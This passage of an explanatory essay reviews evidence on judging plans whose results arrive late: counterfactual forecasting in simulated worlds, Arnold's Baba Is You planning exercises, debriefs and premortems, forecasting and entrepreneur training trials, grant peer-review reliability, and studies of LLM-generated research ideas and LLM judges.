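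IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, set up the FOCUS programme to study judgements of this kind. The agency's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that little research had tested whether such judgements, or the lessons organisations draw from them, are correct. The programme addressed this by asking about simulated worlds, where a computer can go back, change one decision and rerun events from there. One of these worlds was Civilization V, a strategy game in which rival civilisations trade, build and fight. Teams predicted, for instance, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war.

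The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part in the programme, explains the choice of game in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. Like real history, the game is complex and partly random, and early events shape later ones, but it also provides data on what would have happened otherwise.

Replaying a world many times also lets an examiner remove most of the luck from a forecaster's score. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a test designed for AI models, saves a simulated world and runs it forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 700 of the runs, its true probability is about 70%, give or take three percentage points. The examiner can then drop the luck term from the Brier score, which leaves the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Someone who said 60% gets a penalty of 0.01, whether or not the event happened in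 any single run.

There is much less public evidence on what FOCUS found. IARPA states that hundreds of people made predictions and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary contains no figures. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements from an IARPA-funded contest that was very probably part of FOCUS. Participants spent an hour learning one of five simulations, such as the board game Stratego, and three hours learning a method for answering "what if" questions. They then worked in teams of three on 18 questions, for 12 hours over six days. Each person first drew up a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast alone. The team then discussed its disagreements, and members revised their forecasts.

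The best way to combine a team's answers was to include each member's earlier forecast as well as the final one. This lowered the error by 0.0066 compared with a simple average of final forecasts. The gain looks small, and without a margin of uncertainty it is hard to say whether it would appear again. Giving more weight to members who had done well in training made almost no difference, and giving more weight to those who had been more accurate about what actually happened made the answers slightly worse. If these results hold up, neither training performance nor accuracy about real events is much use for finding the people who reason best about what would have happened.

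A simulated world also tests how well people know the simulation. Tetlock said on Conversations with Tyler (*Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox*, 2020) that mastering a game like Civilization V takes a lot of energy. Beginners may do very badly. In a pilot for an earlier version of the AI test in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger asked ten people 24 questions about a similar game, such as how many cities a civilisation would have 30 to 180 turns later. The group's combined forecasts scored about as well as spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers. The pilot was meant only to check that people could take the test, and it was too small to show much about people in general.

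Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" that people who reason well about simulated worlds will do better in the real one. In the 2020 interview, he suggested an indirect check. Beliefs about what would have happened usually go with beliefs about what will happen next, which can be tested later. For example, someone who thinks Russia would have been just as hostile without NATO expansion will probably forecast the effect of new sanctions differently from someone who disagrees. If people with certain beliefs about the past keep making better forecasts, that is some evidence for those beliefs.

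### A test that takes days

Arnold proposes a test made of hard, confusing problems that take hours each and come from domains as different as possible. Each problem has a clear right answer, but the solver has to work out how to approach it. Arnold tried material including physics puzzles, graduate-level science questions and a task in which people had to find a bug in a small program without running it. The puzzle game Baba Is You, which Arnold has used for training, is a similar kind of challenge.

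Most intelligence tests ask many short questions, with a couple of minutes at most for each, so they measure how well people think on the spot and give planning little chance to help. Arnold suspects that questions taking a capable person at least an hour would reveal an "s factor", for "slow intelligence", which would depend on both general intelligence and learnable reasoning skills. To show that it exists, researchers would have to find that people who do well on long problems in one domain also tend to do better on long problems in unrelated domains than their ordinary intelligence scores predict.

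Arnold expected this to be very expensive, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose that scores on any two of the problems correlate at 0.2, which seems plausible for unrelated domains. By the standard formula for the reliability of a longer test, the test would need ten problems to reach a reliability of 0.70. At three hours each, that is 30 hours per person. To detect a correlation of 0.2 between the test and some later measure of success, with the usual 80% power, researchers would need about 194 people and 5,800 hours of testing, and would then have to wait until success could be measured.

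Some readers of Arnold's report doubted that there was much to find. One argued that general habits, such as breaking a skill into parts, produce too many options unless a person knows the domain well enough to discard most of them. If so, scores from different domains would be almost unrelated once researchers allowed for intelligence. Another reader pointed to mathematicians who build excellent mental models slowly, which may be a different talent from planning. In that case, scores might be related across domains for a reason that has little to do with planning.

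Arnold was also developing a training course and worried about teaching to the test, even by accident. He wanted other people to write held-out questions in domains unknown to him, and to check whether his students beat comparable people of the same intelligence. Nobody appears to have built the full test or the independent set of questions. Doing well on both would show skill only at problems whose answers someone already knew.

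## Can people be trained to plan better when results come late?

Planners who wait years for results could practise on problems that take hours and have known answers. Raymond Arnold proposes this in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, particularly for AI alignment research. People would do hard exercises, work out after each one how they could have thought better, and keep replacing the exercises with ones closer to their real work. Arnold considers this last step the most important, writing that "the feedback loop is the primary product".

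Arnold began with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that require little formal physics or mathematics, and aimed to be 95% sure of each answer before looking it up. Arnold also planned two slower checks, one on whether the practice was improving the puzzle solving and another on whether it was improving the day job, where there was no answer key.

The quick check was useful from the first puzzle. Arnold tried several approaches, built models and made estimates, and felt productive, but got the wrong answer. A study partner who relied on thought experiments got it right. In a research programme, that feeling of progress could have lasted for years before anything contradicted it.

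### Planning a level without touching it

Arnold's main planning exercise uses the puzzle game Baba Is You. The rules of each level are short sentences made of word blocks that the player can push. While the blocks BABA, IS and YOU are in a row, the player controls a creature called Baba. If the player breaks up WALL IS STOP, Baba can walk through walls. People normally learn the game by pushing things and seeing what happens.

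Arnold forbids this. In *Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and "Baba is You"*, people have to solve an unfamiliar level on paper first. It takes two to three hours:

1. Study the level without moving, and write down whatever seems relevant. For each unfamiliar element, guess how it might behave.
2. Write a complete plan, with one or two backups where a step could go more than one way. Anyone who gets stuck spends ten minutes listing at least ten ways to approach the problem.
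3. Give each step a probability of going as expected, and imagine what might happen instead. If one of the surprises seems likelier than the expected result, change the plan.
4. Write down a probability for the whole plan and carry it out.
5. If the plan fails, reconsider the assumptions and write another. After three serious attempts, play normally.
6. Spend ten minutes on how to have found the key idea sooner, and whether it applies to other problems.

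Estimating each step's chance of success separately can reveal overconfidence in a plan. Someone who gives each of six independent steps a 90% chance of success should give the whole plan only about a 53% chance.

In *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* (2024), a research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, writes that participants should pretend every attempt takes weeks or months of engineering, while thinking takes little by comparison. Under that pretence, a wrong assumption wastes a lot of work, as it would in a slow project, but the player still finds out about it within minutes.

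### Nine failed predictions

Arnold reports an early trial in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024). Three junior AI alignment researchers did the exercise, each one-on-one with Arnold. Two were new to the game and solved a couple of easy levels before reaching a hard one. The third had played a little before and started near where they had left off.

Each of them decided that the hard level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption about it was true. They didn't find the assumption plausible in itself, but they gave it about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they came up with another doubtful assumption and gave that 70% too. Each of the three made three attempts, and all nine predictions were wrong. Only one person gave a lower estimate, of 60%.

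Eight forecasts at 70% and one at 60%, all for plans that failed, give a Brier score of 0.48, almost twice the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If every plan had a 70% chance of success and the attempts were independent, all nine would fail about once in 50,000 trials (0.3⁹).

The attempts probably weren't independent, because someone who misunderstands a level may fail three times for the same reason. In the extreme case where each person's three attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of nine failures is 0.3³, or 1 in 37. Nine failures would still suggest overconfidence, but much less strongly. The nine predictions also leave out the easy levels, which the newcomers solved by the same method. Arnold, who comments online as Raemon, conceded that this weakened the story.

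The researchers' reasoning had some basis. Levels in a published game have solutions, so if every other route is closed, the last one must be open. But they wrongly assumed that they had thought of every route, and each failure should have made them less sure of this. Suppose someone is 90% sure that their plans for such levels work seven times in ten, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they work only one time in ten. They should give the first plan a 64% chance of working, the second 55% if the first fails, and the third 40% if both fail. Scientists have less reason to argue this way, because a research problem may have no solution.

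Arnold explained in a comment that the three mostly planned forwards from whatever they could already move, and invented their doubtful assumptions only after getting stuck, to rescue the plan. In Baba Is You, the easiest things to move are often irrelevant to the solution, so he recommends starting from the final move and working backwards. Small improvements can mislead people in the same way in strategy games, where a player may be pleased to gain 10 units of production and then find that the next stage requires 100.

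Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people, some of whom were 90% sure of plans that failed. A later group, which included more experienced people from AI safety, seemed to do better. One person found a correct plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low probability of success. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance. That person had expected surprises, but not the kinds of errors that occurred, and the experience left them unsure whether they believed in long-term planning at all.

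It isn't clear why the later group did better. Several of its members were more pessimistic to begin with and also more experienced. Arnold observed how well people planned, but didn't test whether the exercise improved their planning. That would have required testing people before and after, and comparing them with others who did something else. According to the published instructions, Arnold had tried the exercise on about six people, and it might not transfer to the fields that matter most. Arnold also didn't yet have any result from the wider project where one could say "okay this clearly helps".

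### What the workshops produced

In 2024, Arnold began to combine such exercises with work on participants' own plans. Nine people joined the first workshop, which lasted four days, and sent in their plans for roughly the next six months beforehand. Two dropped out during the workshop, and Arnold thought that nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Participants said the most they would have paid was about $800 on average. Six months later the average had risen to about $1,100, although some people had lowered their figure. The initial average for the second workshop was lower, at about $540.

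These prices are proxy measures. People can overestimate how much a course helped them, and a manager with a large budget may put a higher price on the same improvement than a student. The rise after six months is somewhat better evidence than the first impression because participants had tried the methods at work by then, but they couldn't know how those months would have gone without the workshop.

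The Timaeus researcher attended a shorter workshop in October 2024 and valued it at between $1,000 and $10,000. After playing three levels of Baba Is You, the researcher noticed a habit of ruling out possibilities too early in all of them. The biggest benefit may have been a reminder to examine habits of thought that had become automatic. The researcher also wanted to keep practising what Arnold calls metastrategic brainstorming, in which people who are stuck list very different ways of attacking the problem before choosing one. One such way is to try to prove that their favourite solution is impossible. The researcher guessed that such techniques had saved some days of work in the months after the workshop.

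A reader asked how anyone could know whether skills from simple, well-defined exercises carried over to real plans, and suggested checking whether participants had solved problems that had long stumped them. Arnold reported hardly ever feeling stuck on impossible-looking problems after about six months of dedicated practice, but called this weak evidence because people easily deceive themselves about their approach. Arnold gave more weight to noticing, several times a day, that something else was more important to work on.

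*Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024) lists other habits that Arnold found useful both in puzzles and at work, including taking naps, asking what the goal is, and keeping at least three hypotheses in play so as not to interpret all evidence as for or against a single idea. Arnold also learned to recognise the feeling of properly understanding a puzzle. In early attempts, Arnold would run out of doubts, check the answer and usually be wrong. Later, some solutions became so clear that any other answer would have been surprising. If other people can learn to tell these two states apart, it might prevent some of the mistakes that the three alignment researchers made. It would be easy to test whether they can by having them record which state they are in before they see the answer.

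Arnold sketched a controlled experiment in 2023. A large group would spend months on hard problems from several unrelated domains, with each person taking the problems in a random order. If the practice works, people who reach a given problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who reach it early. The random order separates the effect of practice from the difficulty of the problem. Another group would skip the programme as a control.

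Only parts of this plan have happened. Arnold has run six workshops, averaging about four people each, and no controlled results appear to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Arnold now thinks that people mostly need to know whether the training helps in their own jobs, and that a randomised trial would only show what works on average. But the average is the best guide for someone deciding whether to take the course, and people who judge the training by its effect on their own jobs again face late and noisy results. In a later reflection on one of the exercises, Arnold suspected that it helped workshop participants less in the long run because few of them had a reliable way to make it a habit.

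### Reviewing what happened

Controlled evidence does exist for the last step of Arnold's exercise, the debrief. In a debrief, or after-action review, the people involved in an exercise or operation go over what happened, why, and what they will do differently. The US Army has used debriefs for decades, and hospitals and airlines have adopted them.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples totaling 2,136 people. They counted a review as a debrief only if people took an active part, discussed specific events, aimed to learn rather than to assign blame, and drew on more than one source of information. This excluded private diary notes. Debriefs raised performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, enough to put the average person who had one ahead of about 75% of those who did not, if performance follows a bell curve.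 Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25%.

A larger review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021), found a similar average improvement of 0.79 across 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. It probably shares many studies with the first review, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

ACU, an Australian university, rates the evidence from the first review as modest and that from the second as somewhat weaker. Both reviews included studies without random assignment. Results in the first varied widely between studies, and the second found mixed evidence of publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than failures. Some studies only compared the same people before and after debriefing, so practice alone could explain part of the gain. But Tannenbaum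 and Cerasoli found effects of similar size in studies with a separate control group, so practice probably doesn't explain most of it.

Some of the pooled results were real outcomes, such as hospital records, while others were stand-ins, such as simulator and game scores, expert ratings and self-ratings. The average effect was about the same in simulated and real settings. But this effect is on overall performance, and a team can perform better by communicating faster or making fewer slips, without choosing better plans.

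Debriefs also need results to review. The medical research group could hold one every month on recruiting patients and would probably get better at recruiting, but the monthly figures wouldn't show whether it should have chosen programme B. The group couldn't review that choice until three years later, and Baron and Hershey's experiment suggests that its members would judge the choice partly by how it turned out.

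If Arnold's workshops had an effect of 0.67, as in the debrief studies, a trial would need about 35 people in each of two groups to detect it with 80% power. That is roughly three times as many people as have attended the six workshops.

### Imagining failure before starting

A premortem holds the review before the project begins. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, developed the technique. The team's leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has been carried out and failed completely. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, the team shares them, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because the exercise assumes failure, people can name a weakness without seeming disloyal. Arnold's step of predicting surprises is similar, but goes through the plan one step at a time.

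In a premortem, the research group might realize that a hospital could store blood samples at the wrong temperature. The group could then inspect the freezers in the first week. A premortem takes about an hour and does not depend on any results, so it is attractive where feedback is poor.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem technique in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a plan for handling an outbreak of H1N1 flu and randomly assigned them to one of five conditions. One group did a premortem, three criticised the plan in other ways, such as listing its pros and cons, and a control group did neither. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods.

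Confidence is an ambiguous proxy for better planning, because lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A method that made everyone pessimistic about every plan would do well on the same test. The plan wasn't carried out in the experiment, so the results couldn't show whether the premortem would have prevented any failures. A stronger test would randomly assign teams to do a premortem or an ordinary review, let both groups revise and carry out their plans, and compare the outcomes.

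### An hour of training in probability

Forecasting training has been tested on a much larger scale, against real events. Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, and the organisers scored the forecasts once the answer was known.

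*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which the project randomly assigned some forecasters to a course that took less than an hour. Among other things, the course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, to average several estimates, and to revise their forecasts as news came in. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's.

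Part of every Brier score is luck, so a 10% improvement removes more than 10% of the error that skill could have avoided. Suppose untrained forecasters score 0.20 on average, and half of that is luck. Lowering the score to 0.18 then removes a fifth of the avoidable error. That is a good result for an hour of training, and it is more trustworthy than most in this field because it held up in several tournaments.

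The experiment measured forecasting directly, but forecasting is a stand-in for planning. The forecasters did not have to propose a course of action, and their answers didn't change what happened. Most of the questions had answers within months, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

The nine failed predictions show how much one of the two skills can improve without the other. If a course in probability had persuaded the three alignment researchers to say 20% each time, their Brier score would have dropped from 0.48 to 0.04, but they still wouldn't have solved any of the levels. Similarly, better probabilities would help the medical research group choose between programmes A and B, but the group would still have to come up with any other programme itself.

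Practice at estimating probabilities for one kind of question may not improve estimates for another. Arnold became well calibrated in a training game within a couple of hours, but found that the skill didn't carry over very well to predictions about personally important topics.

### Treating a business plan as a set of hypotheses

Experiments with company founders come closest to directly testing whether training improves planning. Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and their colleagues tested whether founders do better if they treat a business plan as a scientist treats a theory. For example, a founder who wants to deliver meals to offices might assume that employees dislike the canteen, that they would pay more for better food, and that one kitchen can serve enough offices. The founder would write down each assumption as a hypothesis, decide in advance what evidence would count against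 it, and test it before renting the kitchen.

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial, which included 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders attended ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught a randomly chosen group to form and test hypotheses, and left the others to rely on their own judgement. Because both groups had the same number of sessions, extra attention or encouragement is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

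The researchers followed the companies for about a year. Founders with the scientific training performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. They were no more likely to give up altogether.

A trial with 116 companies can reliably detect only large differences. If the companies are split evenly and 20% of untrained founders reach some milestone, about 43% of trained founders would have to reach it for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Start-ups also tend to earn little in their first year, so a few unusual companies can shift a whole group's average revenue.

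Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) therefore combined four randomised trials with 759 companies in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making: Large-Scale Replication and Extension*. With that many companies, an increase from 20% to about 29% would be large enough to detect reliably. The trained founders were more likely to abandon their ideas, which the first trial had not found. They also tended to make a few radical changes of direction, while other founders tended to make none or many. The researchers think this is because the training makes founders search more efficiently and doubt their own theories more.

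In these trials, people made real plans with their own time and money at stake, unlike in the experiments with puzzles and flu plans. The measures are also closer to real outcomes. Revenue is a real outcome, but after one year it is only a rough guide to whether the company was worth starting. Whether abandoning an idea was a good decision depends on what the idea would have become. One founder may save years of work by giving up a hopeless company after six months, while another may give up a good idea because an early test happened to go badly.

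A founder cannot tell these two cases apart, because the company no longer exists in either one. Random assignment can help, since the untrained group shows how similar ideas fare when founders pursue them for longer. Researchers would have to follow both groups for many years, including the founders who closed their companies and did something else.

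## Can a plan be judged by reading it?

Most people choosing between plans can't wait years to see how each one turns out. A funder or an investor reads the plans and backs the one that looks best. Readers can score each plan, mark it against a list of criteria, or pick the better of two, all of which take minutes or hours. These methods are worth using if different readers reach similar verdicts and the plans they prefer go on to do better.

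### Scoring research proposals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses expert scores to choose most of the medical research it funds. A few scientists read each proposal and score it, and a panel discusses the more promising ones. The agency turns the scores into percentile ranks, where a lower number is better, and funds proposals roughly in that order until the money runs out.

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment that copied this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers' separate scores agreed at only 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion raised agreement within a panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Members of each panel had converged on a view that other panels didn't share. Someone who saw only one panel's final scores would have thought the reviewers were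 quite reliable.

The experiment was a hard test because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so reviewers were trying to rank proposals that were all fairly good. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analysed 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. The reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4 across all 72 applications, but it was lower, and sometimes zero, when they looked only at the best-rated ones.

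Even 0.4 is low for a decision about several years of someone's work. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the average score of a group of reviewers had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. It also cites an older US study that put the reliability of a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37. At those single-reviewer levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

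Reviewers of proposals to the Marie Curie Actions, a European Union scheme that funds researchers, agreed much more closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were so good. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will agree closely even if they can't tell which is best.

### Do high scores predict good research?

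Economists compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the projects produced. Better scores were associated with more publications, citations and patents. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, projects with scores one standard deviation worse received about 15% fewer citations.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall re-analysed only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, because NIH now seldom funds proposals ranked lower. Among these grants, scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one picked from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no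 citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals and let a lottery choose among them.

Both analyses leave out the proposals that NIH rejected, so neither could show whether reviewers are good at spotting hopeless ones. Looking only at the best-scoring 20% of applications also shrinks any correlation between scores and productivity. If both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 across all applications would shrink to about 0.09 in that group, roughly what Fang and colleagues found. Their result is therefore compatible with reviewers being somewhat useful across the whole pool but hardly able to tell good proposals apart.

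Adding the rejected projects would create a new problem, because funding helps a project produce papers whether or not its plan was good. To avoid that, researchers need to compare people with high and low scores who received the same treatment. A business plan competition in Nigeria came close to allowing this comparison.

### Twenty judges and 4,517 business plans

In 2011, almost 24,000 Nigerians entered YouWiN!, a government competition for people who wanted to start or expand a business. After a first screening and a training course, 4,517 submitted full business plans. The organisers chose 1,200 winners, who received almost $50,000 each on average. They picked 480 for their high scores and the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

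The scoring was more careful than most. Twenty experts in local business received training and marked sample plans before scoring the real ones. They saw no names and spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical plan, which ran to about 13,000 words plus spreadsheets. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* compared the scores with the outcomes of about 2,100 applicants three years later. It analysed winners and non-winners separately so that the grants would not affect the comparison.

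Among the non-winners, the scores did not predict whether a business would be operating, how many people it would employ, or how much it would sell or earn. Applicants with higher scores did slightly worse, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Among the winners, applicants with higher scores tended to have more employees. But they also tended to get larger grants, and the link between scores and employment was no longer statistically significant once McKenzie and Sansone controlled for grant size.

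Other methods did only a little better. Economists had chosen a handful of facts about each applicant, such as age, sex and reasoning ability, and these explained at most 13% of the variation in any outcome. McKenzie and Sansone gave three machine-learning methods 566 facts to choose from, but the predictions did not noticeably improve. Even the best models typically found only 20% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth, while random picking would find 10%. According to Development Impact, a World Bank blog, a short reasoning test alone was often just as good a predictor.

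There was plenty to predict, since among the non-winners a business near the top had 13 times as many workers as one near the bottom. But most of the difference probably came from execution and luck, which even a perfect judge of plans could not have foreseen. All the applicants had also passed the first screening, which removed some of the weakest. McKenzie and Sansone mention a similar competition in Ghana in which judges' scores did have some predictive power.

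### Marking against a rubric

The Nigerian judges marked each plan on ten criteria, including the business idea, the finances and the potential to create jobs. These separate marks might be useful even if the total isn't. The mark for ability to manage predicted all four outcomes for non-winners, even after McKenzie and Sansone corrected for having tested many criteria, but it predicted none of them for winners. The mark for job creation did predict employment among winners, and a business with a mark six points higher had about 1.1 more workers. The mark for the judge's overall impression had no significant link with later success in either group.

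The organisers also asked an independent team to mark 204 of the plans again, and the average score differed by less than half a point out of 100. This is weaker evidence of reliable marking than it seems, because two teams can disagree about every plan and still give the same average.

Readers can also fail to judge criteria separately. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, researchers weakened the parts of a proposal that described the scientific approach or the investigator. Reviewers then seemed to give lower scores for significance, innovation and environment as well, although the text on those was the same. When one flaw lowers all five scores, they provide much less information than five independent judgments would.

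A rubric makes readers consider the same questions and shows applicants where they gained or lost marks. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and a more structured form are among the better ways to raise agreement between reviewers, but they expect only incremental gains. Engineers also use rubric scores as a reward when they train AI systems, so it matters whether a high score predicts how well a plan will work.

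### Choosing between two plans

Asking readers which of two plans they prefer, instead of asking for scores, may not help very much. It removes differences in strictness, such as when one reader gives every plan a 4 and another gives every plan an 8. But in the Norwegian data, lasting differences between reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest depended on the particular application or had no clear explanation.

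Comparing plans in pairs can also take many judgements. Comparing every pair among 100 plans takes 4,950, while a five-round tournament takes 250. In each round, every plan is compared with another that has a similar record so far, and the winner gets a point.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model judge such a tournament. They first tested the method on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after rewriting the papers as project proposals. Models were bad at predicting a paper's scores directly. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71% of the time. After five rounds, the top ten papers in the tournament averaged 6.4 from the conference's reviewers, compared with 4.7 for the bottom ten.

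These were finished projects, though, and the conference's reviewers had seen the results. Si and colleagues wanted to sort ideas that nobody had tried yet and to find out how a language model's ideas compared with people's, so they turned to human experts.

### Rating ideas, then carrying them out

They asked 49 researchers to each write one idea for a project on prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions. The researchers spent five and a half hours on average. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers and generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, but all except about 200 per topic were near-duplicates. They used the tournament to pick the best. For a third group, one of the authors picked the best AI ideas by hand.

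All the ideas followed the same template, including a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback. A language model rewrote them in a uniform style to hide who had written each one. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones did no better than chance. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10.

The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with average scores of 5.6 and 4.8. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. Across reviews, the overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best work, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot.

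The experts also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea in half and checked how often one half could predict which ideas the other half would put in the top or bottom quarter. The predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 72% for the ICLR papers, whose reviewers could see results.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out the rated plans, which is rarely done. They recruited 43 researchers and let them choose topics, but randomly assigned the ideas within those topics, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The recruits didn't know which kind they had. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code,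 also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. With 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores also fell further, and that difference was statistically significant on every measure. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain it, because they reviewed both kinds of project and the human ideas kept most of their scores.

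Part of the fall was to be expected, because ideas with unusually high scores have often happened to get generous reviewers, and tend to score lower the next time. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5, so this effect can explain only about half a point of the nearly two-point fall.

Uneven execution doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Reviewers rated the code equally good for the human and AI ideas, and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. People spent somewhat longer on the human ideas, an average of 113 hours against 94 for the AI ideas. Six of the AI ideas were carried out without their planned studies with human judges. Such a study had helped make at least one of those ideas look exciting on paper, but the result stayed the same when Si and colleagues left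 out all six.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When reviewers had only the idea to read, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Once they had the finished paper, they asked whether the method beat a simpler one, whether the comparison was fair and how much computing it needed, points they had hardly raised before. An idea can therefore get a high score because it would be exciting if it worked, and the AI system seems to have been better than the human researchers at writing such ideas.

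The first scores would have been little help to a funder choosing between these projects. For the AI ideas, the correlation between the first and later scores was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. For the human ideas, it was 0.02 for effectiveness and 0.16 overall. With so few projects, the true correlation could still be moderate. Unreliable scores also lower the measured correlation. If the first scores have a reliability of 0.3 and the later ones 0.5, a perfect correlation between promise and performance would be measured as about 0.39, the square root of 0.3 × 0.5.

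The study covers one small kind of research, with projects that take weeks, and its final measure is still the opinion of reviewers. Those reviewers had experimental results to look at, but readers of a plan for a three-year medical programme have to guess about much more.

### Language models as judges

Language models can read plans much faster than experts can, so many researchers use them as graders. Si and colleagues tested whether five such graders could tell the ideas that experts rated in the top quarter of their first study from those in the bottom quarter. The tournament judge was the most accurate, at 53%, and the reviewer from an automated research system called the AI Scientist was the least accurate, at 43%. With at most 74 ideas in the two quarters, chance can move such a figure by 11 points either way, so none of the five did clearly better or worse than guessing. Comparing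 ideas side by side raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by less than two points and lowered GPT-4o's.

These models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. A stronger model might well match the experts, but the experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time, and their scores poorly predicted how the projects went. Si and colleagues also warn that using a model may reduce variance but add bias. A model may be more consistent than a group of people because it responds to the same superficial feature every time.

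Length is one such feature. Language models tend to rate longer answers more highly, and also answers they wrote themselves. Both tendencies could matter a great deal here, because the AI ideas averaged about 1,190 words and the human ideas about 900, and the model that ranked the AI ideas had also generated them. When one author picked AI ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 matched the model's choices, and the experts gave the hand-picked set a higher overall score, 5.3 against 4.9.

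The more recent *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes some precautions. A language model grades how well AI systems handle consulting cases, with marks for structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. The judge always comes from a different model family than the system it grades, which should reduce any bias toward its own writing. Rewording the prompts changed the score by at most 0.12 points. That is good evidence of reliability, but a judge that consistently gave long answers higher marks would pass the same test.

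For another task, Yang and colleagues grade a business plan by running it in a simulated company and counting the earnings. They tried nine ways of organising the work of GPT-4.1. The one the judge marked highest on the consulting cases earned the second-lowest amount in the simulation. This shows that a system's marks for advice can be a poor guide to how its plans perform elsewhere, but the two tasks differ too much to show that the judge was wrong.

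The quality of model judges also varies substantially from task to task, according to 2025 research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), so each new use needs to be checked against human judgements. The same paper cites a comparison of reviews by models and by experts, in which the models' reviews focused on technical validity and put too little weight on novelty.

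### What a reader can find

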